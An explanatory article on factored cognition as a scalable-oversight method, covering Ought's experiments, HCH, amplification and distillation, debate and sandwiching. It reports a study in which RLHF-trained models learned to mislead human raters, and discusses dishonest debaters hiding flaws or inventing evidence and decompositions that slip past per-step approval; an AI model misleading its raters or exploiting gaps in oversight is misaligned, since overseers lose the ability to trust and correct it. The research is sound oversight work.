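# Factored cognition: splitting hard judgements into small questions for people and language models

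## What problem does splitting a judgement address?

Factored cognition is a way of splitting hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole. Ought, a research non-profit, began developing the idea under this name in 2018 and tested it with human participants. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the contributors as agents "who don't know the big picture". AI safety researchers took an interest in the idea because it might let people supervise AI systems whose work no single person can check.

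The need to split judgements comes from how developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. After a model has learned to predict text, most developers train it further on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces RLHF to the observation that people can often recognise good work on a complex task, even though it is extremely hard to write a formula for it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a variant in which one model, the evaluator, rates the outputs of another, the generator, by rules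 that people have written.

In both cases, training pushes the model towards whatever the rater approves of. If the rater cannot see an error, an answer containing it scores as well as a correct one, so training does not remove the error. It may even make the error more common if the faulty answer reads better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares people's verdicts on a model's answers before and after such training. Approval increased, but correctness did not necessarily improve, and on programming tasks the share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. When a more accurate reward replaced the flawed one, the model's answers became more correct and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

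A rater may be unable to judge work because it requires knowledge they lack or because there is too much of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

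Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. Dario Amodei and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2016, wanted to supervise more work with limited human attention. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Factored cognition could in principle help with both problems, since a small task takes less time to read and usually requires less knowledge to judge.

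Splitting a hard evaluation into simpler ones is one of several approaches. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists it alongside debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. These approaches are still mainly at the research stage. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

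### A claim about a review that no judge may read

In one experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to judge whether claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews were true. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." A review could be 5,000 characters long, and the people judging the claim were not allowed to read it.

The judge is the limited worker who decides whether an answer, or one step towards it, is right. An expert is a participant who knows more than the judge, in this case by having read the whole review. The judge cannot simply take the expert's word, because the expert may be mistaken or may be defending a claim that the expert knows to be false. So the expert has to break the case for the claim into parts that a judge can assess. With invented details, the result might look like this:

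- The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
  - The reviewer praises the film for putting its heroine in charge of the family business.
    - Two short quotations from the review
  - The reviewer describes the film as mocking the men who object to her.
    - One short quotation from the review

This is a decomposition tree, with the main question at the root and smaller questions branching off below it. Each smaller question is a subtask, meant to be answerable without seeing the larger question it was made from. A worker is the person or single language model call that answers one subtask.

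Each judge sees only part of the argument. One sees the subclaim about the family business with its two quotations, and estimates how likely the subclaim is given those quotations. Another sees the main claim and both subclaims, without the quotations, and estimates how likely the main claim is if the subclaims are true. A rival expert, who has also read the review, may add quotations that count against any of these steps.

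Recomposition means combining the answers to subtasks into an answer to the question above them. Ought used a strict form, the weakest-link rule, which accepts the main claim only if the judges find every step beneath it likely to be valid. If they reject the step about the heroine, the main claim is rejected too, however good the other steps look. The rule rejects some true claims, but Ought tolerated this because it cared most about not accepting false ones.

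Questions that matter in practice would need deeper trees. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of someone choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery when two experts disagree. The results may take years to appear and still be hard to interpret, and the person cannot follow everything the experts know. But the person can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts and judge an answer about which factors they discuss. Reliable answers to such questions help the person judge a fuller list of the factors that matter. The person can then judge a comparison of surgery and glasses on each factor, and after that the recommendation. The scheme needs a usable question at every level between the posts and the decision, because wherever one is missing, the person has to go back to trusting the experts.

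### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

Ought's guiding conjecture, the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, holds in its loose form that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly breaking them into subtasks that are self-contained, understandable and easier than the original. A cognitive task is one that produces information or an answer, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or a summary of a story. To test the hypothesis, researchers choose a task that would normally take one person days or weeks, and see whether a group can do it when each member has about ten minutes.

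The demanding requirement is that subtasks be self-contained, meaning that a worker can do one without any knowledge of the wider task. If the original problem is in physics, a worker need not have seen it or even know that it involves physics. In the review example, the subclaim about the family business is self-contained when it comes with its quotations. A request to check whether the rest of the review supports the last worker's impression would not be, because the new worker can't see that impression or the rest of the review.

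A worker cannot absorb a large problem in ten minutes, so any understanding the group reaches has to be written down in questions and answers that others can inspect. The time limit also helps if a model is to learn from examples of people's work, because researchers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes but very few of what a person does in ten years. The limit doesn't have to be exactly ten minutes, and Ought describes a thought experiment with a fifteen-minute limit in which a person can hand tasks to a hundred fast copies of themselves. Ought calls this step amplification.

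The hypothesis is far from obvious. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook solves the next exercise with habits and intuitions built up over many easier ones, which a worker with ten minutes has no time to develop. The group would need to replace that learning with something written down, and it is unclear how much of it can be written down.

People have long divided up work, but they are usually much better informed than participants in factored cognition. An engineer who designs an electric car's battery knows that it is for a car, has years of training, and can talk to whoever is designing the motor. Crowdsourcing is closer to factored cognition. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a worker may see only a fragment of a project, but the customer has usually fixed the division of tasks beforehand, whereas in factored cognition working out the division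 is part of the job. Wikipedia's volunteers organise their own work, but some spend years getting to know a subject.

Factored cognition withholds the overall aim from workers because of the oversight problem. The method is meant for work too large or too difficult for anyone to grasp, and it would fail on that work if workers had to understand the whole before they could contribute. For work that one competent person can finish, withholding the aim is probably a bad way to get things done.

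### Producing an answer and checking one

Factored generation splits up the work of producing an answer. To answer the question of how the film treats gender relations, workers might each summarise the relevant remarks in one paragraph of the review, and others would merge the summaries until someone could write a reply. Factored evaluation splits up the checking of an answer that someone else has produced. In this case the expert has already made the claim about the film, and the workers only test the steps that support it.

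Ought began by splitting up the work of generating answers, then switched in March 2019 to splitting up the work of checking them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Where experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their ability out of tiny steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Finally, generating answers required an extremely large tree of sub-questions for any task of interesting complexity.

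The remaining reason concerns training. Factored generation produces demonstrations, which give a model one good way of doing something but no measure of how much worse another way would be. A judge who picks the better of two answers supplies that measure, in the form RLHF already uses, so factored evaluation could replace the unaided rater in training. However, if both answers are bad, the judge's choice will be bad too.

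### How to test oversight of work the judge cannot assess

We can't tell whether oversight succeeded if nobody knows whether the work is right. Researchers can still test it by creating a knowledge gap artificially. They give experts something that the judges lack and use the experts' knowledge as the answer key.

Bowman and colleagues describe the general design, called sandwiching, which follows a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists or access to their writing. At the end, the specialists assess how well the participants did. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician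 or the medical literature.

In their own simplified trial, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the specialists. One task gave participants five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story of around 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The other used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

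The trial also showed that the gap needs to be monitored. On each task, one of the five participants did far better unaided than the others, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues excluded both from the results because people who already know the answers cannot stand in for overseers who do not. The exclusion fits the design, but it left only four people per task.

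Ought had created the same kind of gap in its 2019 experiments by letting a judge read at most 650 characters, too few to take in a whole review. For the film reviews, Ought counted a claim as true if an expert who had read the text put its probability at 90% or more, and as false if the expert put it at 10% or less. It also checked whether judges could tell true claims from false ones without evidence. Their median confidence was 50% for both kinds, and when they had to choose they were right about 20 of 51, so any success with evidence had to come from the evidence. Unlike in strict sandwiching, where experts only mark the results, Ought's experts also argued their case throughout.

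In these reading experiments, the expert's advantage over the judge is having read the review. A judge who could read it too would catch up in minutes, whereas an AI system might rely on knowledge that nobody could teach a judge in any reasonable time. Ought knew this and planned to widen the gap in stages, from articles to whole books, then to anything an expert could find through Google, and eventually to specialisms that a judge could not hope to learn. Success on reviews is only a first requirement. Failure would be more informative, since an overseer who cannot judge well without reading a short text is unlikely to manage without an expert's training.

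Researchers still use the sandwich design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave a model to build it. The measure of success is how close non-expert supervision comes to what expert supervision would achieve.

### Who took the idea up

The theory began with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who proposed building capable and trustworthy systems out of many limited steps. He later sat on Ought's board. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, presented factored cognition as a research project in May 2018, and Ought ran its main experiments with people between then and January 2020. By 2022 language models could do many of the small tasks. In September of that year Ought released a programming library for chaining model calls, along with a tutorial called the *Factored Cognition*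 primer. The primer uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task. Since then most work on the idea has come from people who build pipelines, which are programs that pass text through several model calls, each with its own instructions and a limited view of the input.

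## How could limited workers judge what none of them could judge alone?

In its general form, factored cognition repeats one procedure at every level of the tree. A worker receives a question and asks a few subquestions. Other workers, who see only those subquestions, answer them in the same way, splitting them further where necessary. The first worker then combines their short answers. The splitting stops when a worker can answer directly in the time allowed.

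*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. The worker at the root asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The worker who receives the cost question asks about construction, maintenance and how to weigh costs now against costs later. A worker further down looks for comparable projects and finds out what they cost, which requires no opinion about the two designs. The workers pass their answers back up, and the worker at the root decides, for instance, whether a more reliable service justifies a higher price. Combining answers can therefore involve value judgements as well as facts.

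When a question concerns a text too long to include in a message, the worker can pass on a reference to the text, and the next worker opens only the relevant part.

### HCH, a person consulting copies of themselves

In 2016 Christiano named the idealised version of this procedure HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. So whenever Hugh asks a subquestion, a copy of Hugh answers it, and that copy can consult further copies. Because the definition refers to itself, writing it out gives an endless tree of Hughs, each working for a short time on one question.

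Christiano meant HCH to define what a person would conclude after as much careful thought as they could use. Nobody can build it, but it is useful for testing the theory. If even perfect copies of a sensible, cooperative person would answer poorly in this arrangement, there is little reason to build an approximation. A later variant, strong HCH, lets the copies write to a shared memory and return to a particular copy that has already worked on part of the problem.

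### How large the tree gets

Suppose every worker above the bottom level asks four subquestions and there are five levels below the root. The levels contain 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, or 1,365 in all. If each task takes ten minutes, including combining the answers, the whole tree takes about 228 hours of work. That is nearly six weeks of full-time work, although no worker spends more than ten minutes on it.

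In general, a tree with *b* subtasks per question and *d* levels below the root contains (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1) tasks. A single path from the root to a leaf contains only *d* + 1. With four subtasks per question, the two grow very differently:

| Levels below the root | Tasks in the tree | Working time for the tree | Tasks on one path | Working time for one path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 14 hours | 4 | 40 minutes |
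| 5 | 1,365 | 228 hours | 6 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | 233,000 hours | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |

The ten-level tree would take one full-time worker more than a century to complete. A method that relies on deep trees therefore has to avoid running them in full. Amplification and distillation do this by training a model to predict the tree's answer, while debate follows only one path through the tree.

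### Amplification and distillation

In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of a model. In distillation, the developer trains the model to give the resulting answers directly. Christiano and colleagues alternate the two, so that each round starts with a better model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person answers simple questions alone. Training the model to copy these answers produces X₀. The person then splits each harder question into four parts and gives each part to a copy of X₀. The combined answers are those of a tree with one level below the root, and training on them produces X₁. The next round uses four copies of X₁ and produces X₂, which approximates a tree with two levels below the root. If every round of training worked perfectly, X₅ would answer as the whole tree of 1,365 tasks would, yet no training example would need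 more than ten minutes of a person's time and four calls to a model.

The scheme resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. As *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains, part of the program predicts good moves, and a slow search of 1,600 steps uses those predictions to choose a better move. Training then brings the predictions closer to the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger.

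Go's rules determine who has won, but amplification has no outside score. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the replies. If the person consistently overlooks something, such as the cost of maintenance, nothing in the training corrects the omission.

Distillation also discards the tree of smaller questions. The finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way, which Christiano and colleagues consider important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But this means people can read the steps behind the training answers, but not the steps by which the trained model answers a new question. The scheme therefore needs training that preserves the quality of the answers on questions nobody has split.

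### Why debate can follow a single path

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements before a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Asked where to go on holiday, one debater might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes two weeks. The debaters pursue only the point on which the answer now depends, rather than listing everything that can be said about either place.

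Suppose one AI system has filled in every answer in the 1,365-task tree, and a false answer at a single leaf makes the root answer wrong. A judge who followed a random path would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching that leaf. An opponent who knows where it is can tell the judge which of the four answers below the root is false, then which of the four below that, and so on. The judge then reaches the leaf after six of the 1,365 tasks, which takes one hour. If the question was split properly, a wrong answer must come from a wrong subanswer or from a bad combination of correct ones, so at every level the opponent can point to one or the other.

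Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are up to about a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The other debater, Bob, says which half, and Alice has to divide that half again. The judge only has to add and subtract until, after thirty divisions, one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

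They also describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose a judge, written H(q, …), works quickly and returns true or false. Alone, the judge can answer questions q in the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. If an AI system may offer a solution x for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. If an opponent may then offer an objection y, the answer is correct when some x survives every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further exchange extends the formula. When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The recursion used in amplification reaches the same class, so in theory the two methods can solve the same problems.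 Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy, since it assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagols (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. For a computation made of *s* elementary operations, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is enough to identify the disputed step and check it. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits. They also proved that the judge needs only logarithmically many bits for every problem that an efficient debate can decide. The length of an argument therefore need not determine how much of it the judge reads. But the result doesn't bound the time a human judge would need, because a claim about a transport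 system is much harder to check than a bit in a formal computation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without having read the rest of the program.

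This works only if the opponent can find the false branch. Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can establish where it holds. The assumption fails if the liar is much more capable than the opponent, or if the flaw in the argument is hidden so well that neither debater can find it. Using the same model for both sides would make them equally capable, but that solves only the first problem. The judge must also be able to trust the material the debaters reveal. In the film-review example, a debater who could invent quotations could defend almost any claim.

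### What has to be true of the pieces

A tree improves on a single worker only if each subtask is easier than its parent. Someone who can't compare two transport designs gains nothing by asking another worker what a good planner would choose, because that question is just as hard. But amplification needs only a modest improvement at each step. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, their answers are still worth training on. The copies may work one after another, and they have no office politics. Christiano and colleagues also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite such politics. However, members of those organisations, like the engineer designing a car battery, usually know the wider task, so the comparison holds only in part.

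Each answer must also include what the worker who asked the question needs. Suppose someone estimating the cost of a tunnel discovers that the ground often floods, which affects reliability as well as cost. If they reply with only a price, the worker comparing reliability won't learn about the flooding. Longer replies would help, but a worker with ten minutes can read only so much. The worker who finds the problem also may not know that it matters elsewhere, because nobody has explained the wider task.

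HCH assumes that every copy of Hugh is trying to help. Strangers or trained models might not be, so a practical system needs some way to check their answers, such as a rival with a reason to challenge them. Honest workers also make mistakes, and a tree with more than a thousand tasks gives them many chances to do so.

Even correct answers are of little use if nobody can put them together. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that books a restaurant for a group. The job has three harmless subtasks: ask a guest which restaurants they like, find one that suits everybody, and book a table. Done in that order, they produce one booking. But a program could use the same subtasks to book every restaurant any guest mentions and only then look for one that suits everybody. A person who approved each subtask separately would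 not see the problem.

Mai and colleagues therefore leave open whether good parts will add up to a good whole. They suggest, among other things, not making the subtasks too simple, since simpler subtasks leave more of the complexity in the step that combines them. This conflicts with making every subtask as easy to judge as possible. In HCH, a person combines the answers at every level and sees only a few at a time. This keeps the combining step small, but those few answers may not contain enough to judge it.

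### Does understanding require one mind?

The main objection in principle is that some problems become clear only to someone who holds the whole problem in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, called a large tree of short-lived workers a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole produces sensible Chinese replies. Yudkowsky worries that the person's good intentions do not influence what the room says, because the person does not understand it.

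Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. He asks how a group of workers could invent it if each starts with arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stops work at the end of that day. They might simply fail, which would defeat the aim of oversight. They might instead succeed by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understands, but that would also defeat the aim, because they could not tell whether the program was serving a good purpose.

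Replying in the same essay, Christiano agrees that well-intentioned parts do not automatically form a well-intentioned whole. He thinks harmful aims arise from particular kinds of optimisation, and that the task is to combine weak agents in ways that add ability without those kinds. He also expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had little time. He sees the remaining disagreement as being about how far thinking can be divided, and proposes to settle it by experiment.

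Strong HCH's shared memory partly answers the objection. One worker could leave notes on calculus for the next, and over many days the group could build up a textbook. But the more the workers rely on the notes for their reasoning, the more they resemble the person in Searle's room. So although shared memory helps explain how the group could solve the problem, it makes it harder to see how any member could supervise the solution.

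A related difficulty is deciding how to split a problem. A historian who wants to know why a town declined might start with its tax records, notice that the decline began when the river silted up, and from then on ask about the river. Each answer changes which question is worth asking next. Someone who works on a problem for years can change direction thousands of times, but a worker with ten minutes can do so only a few times. The worker can ask a colleague how best to approach the problem, and such questions were an important part of Ought's early plans. But the colleague has no more time and knows no more about the town, so delegation saves little if most of the work is finding the right question.

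The best reply is factored evaluation, in which an expert supplies the insight and the workers divide only the job of checking it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on the idea of multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding one. A group of people with ten minutes each might never think of this. Once they have the idea, they can easily split up the checking, and none of them needs to know how anyone thought of it. One worker confirms that dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. Another confirms that every whole number above one has a prime factor. A third needs only those two results to conclude that some prime is missing from the list.

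Debate uses this division of labour, since the AI systems choose both the argument and the point to dispute. Irving and colleagues note that it can therefore work even when people could not think of the right subquestions. A debate can also be much shorter than a tree of subquestions. A tree that compares holiday destinations in pairs needs ten levels to find the best of 1,024. In a debate, one side names a destination, the other names a better one if it can, and the judge compares the two.

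This reply reduces what the workers must do, but it makes a dishonest expert a problem, because whoever chooses how to split the argument can choose a split that hides a mistake. It also works best when, as in Euclid's proof, each step is valid whether or not the checker understands its purpose. Irving and colleagues doubt that all expert reasoning has this form. Experts often rely on concepts that nobody has reduced to rules, and they weigh many kinds of evidence together. A debater can summarise that evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations can simply be added together, as the prime counts can, but it may fail when the importance of one depends on the others.

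For arguments of that kind, how the judges fail matters a lot. A judge who admits to being unable to decide only leaves the question open, but confidently accepting a false answer during training rewards the system that gave it.

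## Could people solve problems when each saw only a piece?

Christiano wanted experiments to settle how far people can divide up their thinking. The closest evidence at the time came from studies of crowdsourcing.

In 2011 a group at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, a system for running complex jobs on Mechanical Turk. One worker divides up the job, for instance by writing an outline for an article. Several others then work on each heading, each doing a small task such as finding one fact about a city's history. Another worker turns the facts under that heading into a paragraph. The researchers fixed this sequence in advance but let the workers choose the headings.

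The researchers used CrowdForge to produce five short articles about New York City. Each took 36 tasks and cost $3.26 on average. They also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers then rated the articles out of five for language, structure, use of facts and general appeal. The group articles averaged 4.01, the individual ones 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia entry on the city 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality, although one worker's bad outline damaged everything others built on it.

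The people writing alone had little reason to try hard, since each was paid about as much for the whole job as an entire group received. Their articles were 60% as long as the groups' articles. The subject also divides easily. A mistake about the city's history doesn't affect the section on getting around, and the software could join the finished paragraphs together.

In a second test, workers compared cars for a suburban family by filling in a table of cars and criteria through 54 small tasks, for $3.70 in total. The researchers couldn't get anyone to make such a table alone, even for more than the whole group earned. Splitting the job therefore got people to do work they would otherwise have refused, but the test doesn't show that it helped them do work beyond their ability.

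The researchers then tried a harder task, turning a scientific paper into a news story. They worked out the steps with two professional journalists. The job took 262 contributions and cost about $100. Workers struggled when asked to read the whole paper and pick out its main point, so the researchers gave them the abstract instead. Four raters scored the resulting opening paragraphs between 1.25 and 6.25 out of seven. The paper had found that social influence helps make songs popular, and that it is very hard to predict which songs will benefit. None of the workers' openings or descriptions of the research mentioned the second finding. Splitting up the task may not have caused the omission, since one of the paper's authors said many professional reporters had missed it too.

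Turkomatic, a 2012 system, gave crowd workers more of the planning by asking them to split up a job as well as do the parts. This partly succeeded, but quality improved substantially when the person who had ordered the work corrected the plan. Factored cognition has to work without anyone in that role. Researchers have since run crowd workflows with language models as the workers.

### Reading questions in 90-second turns

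By July 2018, Ought had tried its method only informally, with one person doing all the splitting and answering. This couldn't test whether the subtasks were self-contained, because the person remembered the main question while working on the smaller ones. Ought therefore planned sessions with several people to find out how much harder the work becomes when each person is isolated.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, about one a week, with 7 to 10 participants each. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies AI risk) and similar organisations. They spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

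Participants used Mosaic, a web application that showed each of them one workspace at a time. A workspace was a page containing a single question and any material passed on by the person who asked it. Participants usually had 90 seconds to answer the question or write subquestions for others. Software assigned the workspaces, because the job had proved too difficult for the human manager Ought had planned to use. It made sure that two people never worked in the same workspace at once and that subquestions were answered before the questions above them.

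A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours when they split it up. Each session lasted only an hour, so the groups solved just a few of the questions they attempted. If the one to two hours is total working time, it is about twelve times what one person needs. If it is time on the clock with several people working at once, the total working time was even higher.

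Needing twelve times as much effort would not necessarily rule out the method. Someone who can't otherwise check an answer might gladly accept that for a reliable check, especially if the workers are copies of a model that are cheap to run. But the participants could presumably have answered SAT questions by themselves, so the sessions mainly measured how much effort splitting adds and could not show whether a group can do more than its members can alone.

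Ought also concluded that the ninety-second time limit made the task harder than necessary, because it made people rush as well as split questions. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters in and 400 out for each workspace. A participant can then think for as long as necessary but still can't take in the whole passage. This is closer to what the theory requires, since an overseer may have plenty of time to consider one step but be unable to read all the work it belongs to.

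To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited budgets who knew all the background. Suppose a question about a character's motives depends partly on what happened in the second paragraph. Everyone expects a group could find this out, so watching it do so would teach the researchers little. An oracle answers that subquestion directly and leaves the harder one about motives to the others. But a success then no longer shows that the isolated workers could have done the whole job. The oracle may also give a more useful answer than an isolated worker would, because it comes from someone who knows why the question is being asked.

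The groups also needed shared rules. Each workspace had a time budget, and a participant could pass some of that time on with a subquestion. The recipient could use all of it or return any that seemed unlikely to help, and participants never agreed on which to do. Strangers would have even more trouble agreeing, so Ought decided it needed people who would keep coming back and could learn together how to split questions.

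Ought called these sessions exploratory and was reluctant to draw conclusions from them. It tentatively thought that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also thought the sessions had probably not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

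### Programming in ten-minute turns

In Relay, its other experiment that autumn, Ought had programmers work in sequence instead of using a tree. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left and passed the notes and code to the next. Buck Shlegeris, who had helped to write the 2018 paper on amplification, came up with the idea as a game. He expected such short turns to slow some tasks much more than others. Building the visible part of a web application might take less than twice as long as usual, because the next step is often obvious. But he doubted that any number of ten-minute turns would let him translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

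The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program to solve. A simple example is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Because the website checks answers automatically, the players knew at once whether an answer was right.

Ought reported in December 2018 that 98 people had signed up and taken 281 turns on 40 problems, totalling about 47 hours. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the experiment, and the researcher Owain Evans later gave the figures as 103 players and 48 hours. In both accounts, the players solved four problems.

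Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of the players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. They described four of the relays in some detail:

| Problem | Players or turns | Time at ten minutes each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 turns | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 turns | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by one hundred-millionth |
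| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved because of a probable one-line bug |

In the last problem, the players had to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits had already appeared in a number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The program would therefore reject 9876543210, which meets both conditions, because the 9 would be marked as missing. The line was still there when the last of the 41 players finished. By then the program and the problem were so complicated that nobody could easily find the mistake in ten minutes.

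A single programmer could have made the same mistake, but would have remembered writing the line and what it was supposed to do. Each new relay player instead had to either use up the turn checking code written by strangers or trust it, which left the bug in place.

Notes caused a similar problem. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document listing everything others had tried, with no clear next step, and spent the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a small job that made sense by itself. On a problem about prime numbers, for instance, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

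Some groups worked this out as they played. Players began to mark which notes were still useful, restate the problem more simply and write tests for finished parts of the code. Some spent whole turns tidying up for the next person. Players usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible themselves and began to prepare the next person's turn. Most people played only a few times, so many never reached that point.

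The low success rate is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks. Players took 281 turns, an average of about seven turns or 70 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed. Fifteen of the 40 problems received fewer than five turns, so many relays stopped before the players had spent as long as a good programmer would have needed alone. The players' skills also varied, and some could not have solved these problems even with unlimited time. Nobody gave the same problems to comparable people working alone, so Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

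Relay also tested only part of the theory. Each player could read the original problem and all the earlier notes, so only the time limit restricted what a player could learn. Workers in a tree see far less, but they also don't have to read a document that grows with every turn. The trouble with the ten-page notes is therefore stronger evidence against passing a whole problem down a line than against passing separate questions down a tree.

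### What small failures say about large trees

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people should have expected these results. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work. The participant said that eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would recognise the difficulty.

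Wentworth argued mainly from ordinary work, with Relay as a further example. A business owner knows what a contract is for, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth argued that together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer, even though businesses have had centuries and plenty of money to solve this problem. He expected sandwiching experiments to have the same problem. Bowman and colleagues found later that year that combining a person with a model helped, but their results don't show that the pair can match someone who has both kinds of knowledge.

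An engineer who joined the discussion explained why design work is hard to divide. The engineer had found that on a team of ten, everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else until their knowledge largely overlapped. The best way to solve a problem with a laser might be to change the software, and the best way to solve a problem with a chip might be to notice that the customer needed something slightly different. Replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project, because nobody would know enough to notice such solutions.

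Despite these examples, splitting sometimes works, as it does on production lines and in markets where many firms make interchangeable parts. But an overseer who relies on splitting needs it to work for nearly every part of a problem, and a single part that people can't split may make the method fail.

The researcher Wei Dai replied that the comparison with companies was misleading, because economists generally attribute waste in organisations to people wanting different things, whereas the copies in HCH all have the same aim. Wentworth answered that people also need to find out how their choices affect others. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk. They had the same aims but still didn't know how to weigh one person's walk against another's takeaway meal. They saved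 most of that time by putting a price on each unit of infection risk and letting everyone decide what was worth paying for. A tree of identical, well-meaning workers would still need some way to pass on information about such trade-offs.

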